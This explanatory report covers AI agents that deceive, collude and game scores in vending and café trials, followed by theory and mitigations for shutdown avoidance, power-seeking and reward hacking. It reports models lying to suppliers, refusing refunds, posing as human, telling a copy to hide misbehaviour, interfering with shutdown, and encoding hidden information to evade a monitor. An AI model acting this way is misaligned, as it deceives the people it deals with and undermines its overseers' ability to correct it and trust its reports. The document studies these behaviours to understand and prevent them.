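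In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda. After its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, the model told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

A false quote lowers the price only if the supplier believes it. If the model chose the quote to deceive the supplier into lowering the price, the behaviour is strategic in the strict sense, and the calculation in its notes is fairly good evidence that it did. The choice came from the model's reasoning about the instruction and from whatever in its training shaped that reasoning. Like the language models that set prices, it did not learn the habit by being scored during the simulated year.

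Customers had less influence than suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an arena round from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and processing costs because there was no clear penalty. A real shop would risk its reputation or a lawsuit, but refusing refunds raises the balance if the simulation deducts nothing for unhappy customers.

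The rivals in that round could email each other under pseudonyms, so they did not have to signal through prices, as the programs in the pricing experiments did. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. Claude Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, yet it later proposed price floors and a division of products. Because the model had written down the rule, "knowingly" is easier to defend here than for a robot arm that flips a block.

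By September, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. So a newer model can behave better or worse than its predecessor when given the same instruction.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Lying may still have been profitable for the other models, since the models also differ in how well they buy and price their stock. Measuring the gain from false quotes would require running the same model with and without them.

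### Shops with real customers

Agents running real shops have so far lost money more often than they have exploited anyone. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial by Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal in December 2025. One Claude agent ran a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices with $1,000 in starting funds, and another acted as chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

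These purchases served neither the stated objective nor its purpose, so they can't be called a strategy for making money. The simulated shops came later and used newer models, so the trial doesn't establish that agents behave better with real customers. The weaker model in the trial may simply not have been good enough at business to profit from misconduct.

Andon Labs has since put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributed such orders to the model losing track of earlier purchases, because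 it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that months later the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. According to a barista quoted in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), one reason for the low sales was that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether after unsold pastries went to waste in the summer. This reduced waste but led lunchtime customers to walk out.

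This resembles gaming a proxy, except that nobody had told the agent to minimise waste. If the barista's account is right, the agent adopted that target itself as a means to profit, then pursued it at the expense of profit. An open instruction allows this kind of mistake because the agent has to work out its own intermediate goals.

One of Mona's methods was closer to the false quotes. According to e15's *Kavárna, kterou řídí umělá inteligence*, the agent sometimes posed as a human employee when dealing with real officials whose permits mattered to the café, because it judged that this made its requests more likely to succeed. It apologised when people pointed this out.

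### Do staged tests exaggerate the problem?

Critics can object that most of this evidence comes from tests that invite misconduct. *BAITBENCH* deliberately includes shortcuts, and Gui chose tasks hard enough that an honest attempt would stall. According to Futurism, the instruction in the simulated shop was to maximise profits "at all costs", which a model might reasonably take as permission to bargain hard. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and act on that knowledge. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that it was in "a benchmark setup" and used this to guess where the answer might be.

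These are good reasons to doubt that the percentages show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, but weaker reasons to think it occurs only when someone provokes it. While preparing training tasks, and without intending to study cheating, Gui first saw agents searching for finished repairs. Dharna and colleagues left most staged demonstrations out of their collection and concentrated on cases that surprised researchers who were working on something else.

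The best evidence from everyday use comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI shared some of the incidents it found with METR, which reports that the model attempted to deceive or to get round restrictions. In some cases, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR published its account under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed it, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. The account gives little detail, but it is credible because a company has little reason to invent such incidents about its own product.

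METR found it reassuring that the incidents were easy to see, because this suggests that monitoring would also catch something worse. But it warns that a later model could show fewer incidents because it has learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026, agents in a staged test acted on systems outside it, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

None of these cases includes a count of the jobs in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate how often agents use unintended strategies. A company that uses coding agents could estimate its rate by reviewing complete logs, as Ludwig and colleagues did. Test results alone would not be enough, because a copied fix passes the same tests as an original one.

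## Does a narrow goal give a system reason to gain resources or avoid being stopped?

A copied bug fix helps an agent pass one test, but more money, more computing time, wider access to a company's systems, or staying switched on until the work is finished would help with almost any job. Narrowing the agent's objective therefore may not make these useless.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

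*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a similar claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one such goal if the final goal extends some way into the future, because an agent that is still running later can do more to achieve it. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them achieve many other goals.

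The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In an article for Scientific American, he imagines a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, or as Russell put it in slides from 2019, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

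### What the coffee argument assumes

Fetching coffee is a very narrow task, so the argument doesn't require an ambitious goal. It does require four things of the machine:

- Something compares plans or behaviours and keeps the better ones.
- The comparison takes account of what a stop would do.
- The machine can affect whether the stop happens.
- The score depends on an outcome that a stop would prevent.

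The Alignment Forum's entry on Russell's phrase includes the second premise, that the agent is aware enough to understand that if it stops operating, the coffee won't be fetched.

| System | Compares plans? | Takes account of a stop? | Can affect the stop? | Loses score if stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught robot | No | No | No | It has no score |
| Route planner | Yes | Only if its model includes stops | Only by choosing another route | Only if predicted delays count |
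| Learned gripper policy | Training does | Only if stops occurred in training | Only through its movements | Yes, during training |
| Task agent | Yes | Often | If its tools reach that far | Depends on its training |

The taught robot meets none of the premises. It simply halts when someone opens the door, as machinery rules require.

A route planner can meet all four in a small way. Suppose one aisle takes a mobile robot 40 seconds, but there is a 30% chance that a person there will trigger a 60-second stop. The expected time is

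40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 seconds

and a planner that counts such delays will choose a longer aisle that takes 50 seconds and has no people in it. The planner has avoided a stop, and the warehouse manager is probably glad. It could not have disabled the sensor instead, because its plans consist only of routes.

A learned gripper policy can come to avoid being stopped without representing a stop, because training reinforces movements that earn more reward. Suppose an operator ends an attempt whenever she sees the gripper crush a parcel, and the arm earns nothing more in that attempt. Training will then favour movements that lead to fewer stops, which might be gentler grips or grips she can't see from her chair. But once training ends and the network is fixed, it can't work out a way round a stop button that played no part in its training.

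A task agent comes closest to Russell's robot. Suppose the manager who typed "keep the line moving" plans to shut the agent down at noon for an update. The agent may find the notice in the staff messages and predict that the line will stop, and it may have permission to edit the maintenance schedule. A good human assistant might well suggest moving the update to midnight, but an agent that moved it without asking would be overriding a decision about its own shutdown. In staged tests of how language models respond to being shut down, some models interfered with the shutdown.

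### Tracing a path from the decision to the score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the third and fourth premises into a criterion that an engineer can check on a diagram. In their causal influence diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, another is its score (which they call "utility"), and the rest are things in the world. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the score depends on how the decision affects that variable, considered separately from the decision's other effects. This is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

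For an agent whose score is the number of parcels moved, part of the diagram might be:

agent's steps → stop button works → agent keeps running → parcels moved → score

The button lies on the path, so an incentive to control it is possible. Now suppose the developer scores the agent differently. A separate program estimates how many parcels each plan would move if nobody pressed the button, and the agent's score is that estimate:

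agent's steps → estimated parcels without a stop → score

manager's decision → stop button → agent keeps running → parcels moved

The button still stops the agent, and the company still loses parcels when that happens, but the loss no longer affects the agent's score. The agent cannot raise its score by controlling the button, so it has no incentive to do so.

This repair follows one of Everitt and colleagues' examples. A program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has an incentive to influence users' opinions, since opinions affect what people click on. If the program instead earns reward for the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, the incentive disappears, as long as the prediction leaves out the effects of changed opinions. Similarly, if the estimate of parcels accounted for the risk of a stop, the path through the button would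 return.

An engineer could also try to cut the first arrow, by wiring the button to a relay that no software can reach. That blocks the most direct path but leaves another one:

agent's steps → what the manager sees → manager's decision → stop button → agent keeps running → parcels moved → score

An agent that can't touch the relay might still benefit from keeping fallen boxes out of the camera's view. If training or planning selected that behaviour because it kept the manager from pressing the button, the behaviour would be strategic in the strict sense.

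The same test applies to resources. If an agent can spend money on servers that help it move more parcels, its budget lies on a path to the score. Control over a budget the agent can't increase would still be valuable, but Everitt and colleagues count an incentive only where the agent's decision can affect the variable.

### Why a path doesn't predict behaviour

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers produces the incentive, and that no numbers can produce it without one. The diagram therefore can't show how strong an incentive is. The engineer also has to know the causal links, including the hidden scores that shaped a task agent in training.

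A system with a strong incentive may still be unable to act on it, or may not tend to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive depends on whether the best possible policies would benefit from controlling something, while an intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its actual policy. A poorly trained agent may have an incentive to control the button but never discover that the button matters.

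The lack of an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the button will work. The agent in the second diagram might stack parcels in front of the button because the space is free. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, even if every optimal policy has them.

### A robot that isn't sure what the coffee is worth

Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about its objective. In his model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to let it go ahead. Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the person stops harmful actions and allows the rest, waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0.

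Suppose there is an 80% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it is worth −30 because the robot would have to push past someone on crutches. The expected values are

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better because the person knows which case it is. The robot therefore has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone.

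If the robot is certain that the coffee is worth 10, waiting can't be better than acting. If the person also presses the switch by mistake one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* reaches the same general result, that an agent that treats its reward as certain has an incentive to disable the switch.

A narrow objective can be a problem if a machine treats it as a complete statement of what people want. Given an exact score such as "one point per cup delivered", such a machine has nothing to learn from a person who reaches for the off switch. The remedy requires a robot that treats its instruction as evidence about what people want, though the instruction can still be as narrow as fetching one cup of coffee.

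### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the examples so far, someone knew how the system was scored. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what can be proved without knowing the score. They use Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of situations, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one situation to another. A reward function gives every situation a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

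Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three situations: switched off, in room A, or in room B. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these situations in six ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in only two of them, and staying on is optimal in the other four. With a hundred rooms, being switched off would be best in only one of every 101 assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds much more generally. When the goal is to maximise average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, because shutdown is a single situation with no way out and there are many alternatives. "Most" here means most of the reward functions produced by rearranging the same rewards among different situations.

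They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward the agent could obtain, averaged over many reward functions. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with n situations to choose from has power

n ÷ (n + 1)

so being switched off has a power of ½ and a choice between two rooms has a power of ⅔. An action seeks power if it leads to situations with a higher figure. Such actions aren't always optimal. In one small example in the paper, the action leading to more power, ¾ against ⅔, had only a one-in-three chance of being the better choice.

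The theorems assume an optimal policy in a finite model where the agent can fully observe its situation, which excludes most machines in use. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of its situation. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

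The tendency also depends on counting rewards over an unlimited future. In the paper's main example, it disappears if only the reward in the next situation counts, because each of the two branches is then equally likely to be better. A related theorem about keeping options open holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, but it requires the environment to meet a symmetry condition that is hard to satisfy.

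Counting reward functions is most useful to someone who doesn't know which one a system has. Turner and colleagues concede that designers choose rewards deliberately, not at random. For a narrow task, the designer can examine the reward function directly. If a system earns a reward for every parcel it moves, forever, shutdown is the worst possible outcome. But if its task is to deliver a single coffee and all later situations earn the same reward, it has no reason after the delivery to prefer staying on to being shut down.

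### Tools, services and the demand for agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that much of the danger comes from building agents when tools would be enough. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but doesn't try to maximise any "utility". According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, the program plots a route and shows it to the user but doesn't drive the car.

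Karnofsky is right about Google Maps, even though the program compares and scores routes. It scores routes on a map, so nothing that happens to the computer or the car afterwards can change the score.

A program that only displays answers can still have an incentive to affect the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) examines whether a question-answering system has an incentive to influence events with its answers instead of passively predicting them. Suppose a program forecasts how many parcels a bay will handle tomorrow, and its developer rewards accurate forecasts. If it forecasts 200, the manager may bring in only enough staff for 200, and the forecast comes true. The forecast can then affect the program's score by changing what the manager does. The developer could prevent this by training the program only on forecasts that nobody had read before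 the day was over.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to treating advanced AI as a single mind. He writes that studies of very advanced AI have typically assumed a rational agent that pursues a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking of AI as a wide range of services, each with a bounded task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of Google Translate, which could become far better than any human translator and still only translate. Such a service can be extremely capable without needing to secure resources for the future.

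The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents, which act for themselves and learn from the results, will outcompete tools, which only compute and advise, because agents will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself, since it is one of its owner's most effective resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want it.

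The word "want" in these titles is misleading, because developers and customers are the ones who turn tools into agents. A route planner does not gain an incentive to drive just because drivers would pay for it to do so. But Gwern's argument has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build, since they now sell coding agents. This weakens Drexler's position less than Karnofsky's, because a coding agent that fixes one bug and stops is still providing a bounded service. Drexler does not dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

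### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher Gallow questions the convergence thesis itself in *Instrumental Divergence*. He distinguishes the claim that an agent would benefit from having some resource from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. The word "incentivised" tends to blur the two. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

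His clearest example is a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the delivery.

Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and works out which choices become more likely. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

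This seems to contradict the theorem about shutdown, probably in part because the two analyses treat the time after shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, nothing further happens once the agent is off, so shutdown counts as one outcome among many. Gallow's agent can have preferences about the entire future of the world, which could continue in countless ways after the agent is shut down, including ones where someone else delivers the milk.

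Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. Gallow also sets aside the objection that an agent trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. This objection matters a good deal for narrow systems. For such an agent, the benefits and drawbacks of the particular job are a better guide than any average over possible desires.

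### Does an end point remove the incentive?

For an agent that can prevent a stop, the net gain from doing so is roughly

p × L − c

where p is the chance of a stop before the job ends, L is the score that the stop would cost, and c is the score that the agent gives up by spending effort on prevention. Suppose prevention costs 1 point. On a ten-minute job worth 100 points, with a 0.2% chance of a stop, prevention saves 0.2 points on average and isn't worth the effort. On a month-long job worth 10,000 points, with a 50% chance of a stop, it saves 5,000.

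A short horizon therefore usually weakens the incentive, because there is less time for a stop to occur and less work to lose. But if the manager announces that she will switch the agent off halfway through the ten-minute job, p becomes 100% and L is about 50 points. Preventing the stop is then clearly worth giving up 1 point, however short the job is. Training methods that shorten the horizon also leave this incentive in place if the stop falls within the shorter horizon.

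A deadline does more to discourage an agent from gathering resources than from disabling its off switch, because new resources have to become useful before the job ends. An agent with ten minutes left gains nothing from a server that takes an hour to set up, but disabling the switch can help it within seconds.

An end point makes L zero once the job is done only if the agent has nothing left to gain. In Bostrom's example, an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Suppose success is worth 100 points, the agent is 99% sure of it, and each check, with any correction, removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk of failure. The first check adds 0.9 points to the expected score, the second 0.09, and the third 0.009. If each check carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the agent checks once and stops. If there is no penalty,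 it always has a reason to check again, and to stay switched on while it does.

To remove the incentive entirely, the designer has to make L zero throughout the job or give the agent no way to affect the stop. L is zero if the score doesn't depend on stops, as in the second diagram, or if the agent can resume later without losing any points. It is also zero if another copy of the program finishes the work and the score counts the result regardless of which copy produced it. An end point alone is not enough, because a robot told to deliver one coffee by ten o'clock still fails if someone switches it off at five to ten while it is carrying the cup.

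## Which restrictions on method work, and what do they cost?

An engineer who tells a robot to deliver a single coffee can restrict its method as well as its objective. The engineer can remove some of the robot's possible actions, keep it close to behaviour people already trust, score its steps instead of its results, or check its work with scores not used in its training. Each of these either reduces output or takes people's time.

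### Forbidding an action or charging for it

Suppose the arm in the loading bay can place 10 parcels a minute on the belt or throw 16, and earns a point for each. The company can subtract 4 points a minute for throwing, or it can remove the throwing motions altogether:

with the penalty: throwing earns 16 − 4 = 12 and placing earns 10, so the arm throws

with throwing removed: only placing is left, and it earns 10

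A penalty of 7 points would stop the throwing only until a faster motor raised the rate to 18, much as the lateness penalty for the carpet failed on a longer day. Removing the throwing motion works whatever the rate, but it also prevents harmless throws, such as throwing a bag of clothes.

The engineer can list either the forbidden actions or the permitted ones (an allow-list). Either list will have gaps. If an allow-list omits a useful action, the arm gets stuck and someone notices, but if a list of forbidden actions omits a harmful one, the arm can use it for months before anyone notices. An allow-list is therefore safer, but it takes more work to maintain.

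Neither list is enough for an arm that works near people, because the same movement can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next. Engineers can add a filter that checks each proposed movement and replaces it if it is unsafe, a method called shielding. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, including several such filters. One, by Thumm and Althoff, allows a movement only if the arm could still stop completely before a person could enter its range, and otherwise stops the arm.

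Thumm and Althoff used their filter while training a policy in simulation with recorded human motion. The filter also improved the policy, because collisions no longer cut attempts short. Wan and colleagues describe another method, which sped up training by giving the policy the whole set of permitted movements before it chose one. Removing bad actions can therefore save the time a learner would have spent trying them.

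Once the arm is at work, the main drawback of a filter is that it is overcautious. For one kind of filter, engineers compute in advance every position the robot could reach while following any of a family of paths, including its steering errors. Every path ends with braking, so if the filter approves no new path, the robot finishes its last approved one and stops. The engineers deliberately overestimate the region the robot could reach, so the filter also rejects some safe paths. If an arm needs 6 seconds per parcel and the filter makes it wait 3 seconds on every tenth one, the average rises to 6.3 seconds and output falls from 600 parcels an hour to 571.

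A filter's guarantee holds only if its measurements and its model of the robot are accurate. Some filters use a neural network to approximate a mathematical function that engineers have proved safe. Wan and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply to the network unless someone verifies the network separately. The guarantee also covers only what the engineer defined as unsafe, and that definition may leave out damage such as crushed eggs.

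### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Nobody can list every bad way to stack a pallet, but a company may have records of people stacking pallets well. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for using a starting point like these records. Taylor was concerned about software that maximises a score that omits something important, such as a stock-trading program scored on the money it makes but not on whether it causes a crash.

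Taylor presented an alternative, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as a record of how experienced staff place parcels, and ranks those placements by the score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one.

Suppose the record holds 1,000 equally likely placements and q is 0.1. The quantilizer keeps the 100 with the highest scores, so the probability of each rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. No placement becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, which means that

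expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm of the trusted behaviour

If the staff's placements cause 2 cents of damage on average, the quantilizer's placements cause at most 20 cents on average, however badly someone chose the score. The average reaches 20 cents only if all the damage comes from the 100 placements with the highest scores. Drawing ten placements at random and using the best has the same limit, because each placement gets ten chances to be drawn.

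This limit is useless if ten times the trusted level of harm is already too much. Suppose one placement in ten million starts a fire that costs €1 million. The average damage is then 10 cents per placement, so the quantilizer's limit is an average of €1, which may be more than the company earns from moving a parcel.

Repeated choices weaken the limit quickly. If the arm picks each of five movements separately from the top tenth, a harmful sequence of five can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as before. The engineer can avoid this by ranking whole sequences, but then she needs a record of them.

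A quantilizer also loses most of the benefit of search. It can never choose a method that the staff have never used. If only one recorded placement in a million is much better than the rest, q has to be about one in a million to pick it reliably, which raises the limit on harm to a million times the trusted level.

Many training methods instead penalise distance from a safe policy, as in the formula for the drawer robot. Choosing the weight of that penalty, here called λ, can be impossible, as with these invented figures:

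| Policy | Reward | Distance from the safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting policy | 10 | 0 |
| Real improvement | 14 | 4 |
| Exploit | 30 | 5 |

The improvement beats the safe policy only if 14 − 4λ is more than 10, so λ must be below 1. It beats the exploit only if 14 − 4λ is more than 30 − 5λ, so λ must be above 16, and therefore no value of λ lets the improvement beat both.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four small grid worlds, each with a built-in exploit. They looked for a λ at which a policy trained on the true reward ranked above both the safe policy and an exploiting one. In one world, the agent can flip a switch that changes the reward for a worthless rock from −1 to 10. No λ worked there in any of ten runs, under any of four versions of the test.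 In the other three worlds, the share of runs with a workable λ ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the world and the version.

The test compared finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty, and its authors were promoting a rival method. Still, the arithmetic explains the failures. A penalty on distance from the safe policy can favor an improvement over an exploit with a higher reward only if the exploit is so much further away that its added penalty outweighs its extra reward.

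### Judging each step

A developer can also reward each step for its quality, which researchers call process supervision. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough if training also credits early steps with later rewards, because an early step can then earn reward by making a later check easier to pass.

Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what training maximises at each step:

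ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is a person's or program's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps with no immediate benefit, but only if the overseer can see why they would help later. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the agent has no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval itself.

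Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made it trivial to write a program that passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, unseen tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the unseen tests. The rewards for each step were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

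The starting model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model explored.

The second setting involved invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then read only the new version and accepted or rejected it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

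With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For two applications that differed only in the word "Welsh" or "English", it described the same finances more negatively for the English applicant. When the researchers switched the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

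Training probably selected the coded tone because it helped the model's own next step, not because it hid nationality from the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released. The policy from ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task properly in 7.7%. The MONA policy never exploited the camera and succeeded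 properly in 99.9% of attempts.

These figures make MONA look better than it would usually be, because the approval came from a policy that already did the job correctly, which an overseer rarely has. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job, and looking further ahead also made the exploit more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well without exploits when it looked some intermediate distance ahead.

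Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval from small models that had learned to predict proper behaviour and exploits. The best run had no exploits, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each condition once. A policy that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit anything, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

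The overseer's approval also has to be based on a prediction. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The exploit came back because the fixed copy responded to the tone of the summary. An overseer who approves whatever worked after seeing the result brings back the problem that MONA was meant to solve.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The developer therefore has to make each step small enough to judge, and a person or another system has to judge every one. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

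### Checks from outside the training

Monitoring depends on a trustworthy score. Wan and colleagues found that the cheaper and more frequent a robot's scores are, the less a high score indicates about how well the robot did the task. A person's judgement is close to what the company wants, but it is slow and expensive. A neural network can score every frame of a video, but it may make errors that the robot learns to exploit during training.

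Wan and colleagues propose scoring the robot twice, once with the verifier (the scoring program) that trained it and once with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained on. They then compare the gains between the first and last versions of the policy:

share of the gain that transfers = gain on the panel ÷ gain on the training verifier

Suppose the training verifier's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the panel's rises from 0.38 to 0.47. The gains are 0.30 and 0.09, so only 30% of the improvement appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio would mean the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The ratio is unstable if the training score hardly changed, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains alongside it.

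The proposal takes less work than having people label every attempt, but researchers haven't yet tried it on robots. A panel can also make the same mistakes as the training verifier. In the drawer experiments, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both rewarded the arm for opening the wrong drawer, so if one had served as the panel for the other, it might well have confirmed a false gain. A useful panel needs different kinds of evidence, such as readings from a sensor on the drawer, not just more programs that analyze the same video.

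Even a good panel stops being an independent check once a developer uses it to choose between policies. If she trains fifty policies and keeps the one that the panel scores highest, she needs a fresh check to find out how good that policy is.

### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

Opryshko and colleagues' own method, modification-considering value learning, applies a check during training, before an exploit becomes a habit. The learner first uses some experience that contains no exploits to estimate how much reward different behaviour will bring. When a later reward differs noticeably from the estimate, the program trains two copies of the learner for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current estimate and keeps the new experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

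In one task, a simulated arm has to reach a target that moves between attempts. The researchers added a fault that gives 50 points when the arm's tip stays in one small region for 15 frames in a row. The ordinary learner discovered the fault when a target happened to be in that region, then exploited it. With the check, a copy of the learner trained on those 50 points neglects the targets. That behaviour scores lower under the current estimate, so the program discards the experience.

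Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. Training took longer, at 135 minutes instead of 75 on the reaching task and 272 instead of 65 on the slowest task.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the check. In five of the seven tasks, the researchers got equally good results by freezing the reward estimate after the early, exploit-free experience. The check clearly helped in one of the other two, where performance collapsed without it. In the last task, the comparison was unfair because the check also used an accurate model of the world. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the exploit-free early data, and the method gave no protection without it.

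The method can't correct an estimate that already gives the wrong thing a high value. In the racing boat example from Opryshko and colleagues, if the learned estimate gives hitting targets a high value, circling in the lagoon scores well and passes the check.

In one of their experiments, giving a suspicious experience a large negative reward worked less well than discarding it, which is another reason to prefer removal to penalties. The penalty taught both copies to avoid the exploit, so comparing them no longer showed where the experience would lead.

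### The surprises worth keeping

Opryshko and colleagues also tried discarding every experience with a surprising reward, without training any copies. That learner never reached the best performance, because some of the surprising rewards came from better ways of doing the job, not from faults.

Requiring an overseer's approval has the same drawback. Farquhar and colleagues write that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because human experts did not foresee the move's value. Winning at Go is exactly what the designers wanted, though, and most tasks are scored by a less exact measure. When a robot arm's parcel count rises for a reason nobody understands, the arm may be gripping parcels better or tripping the light beam twice for each one.

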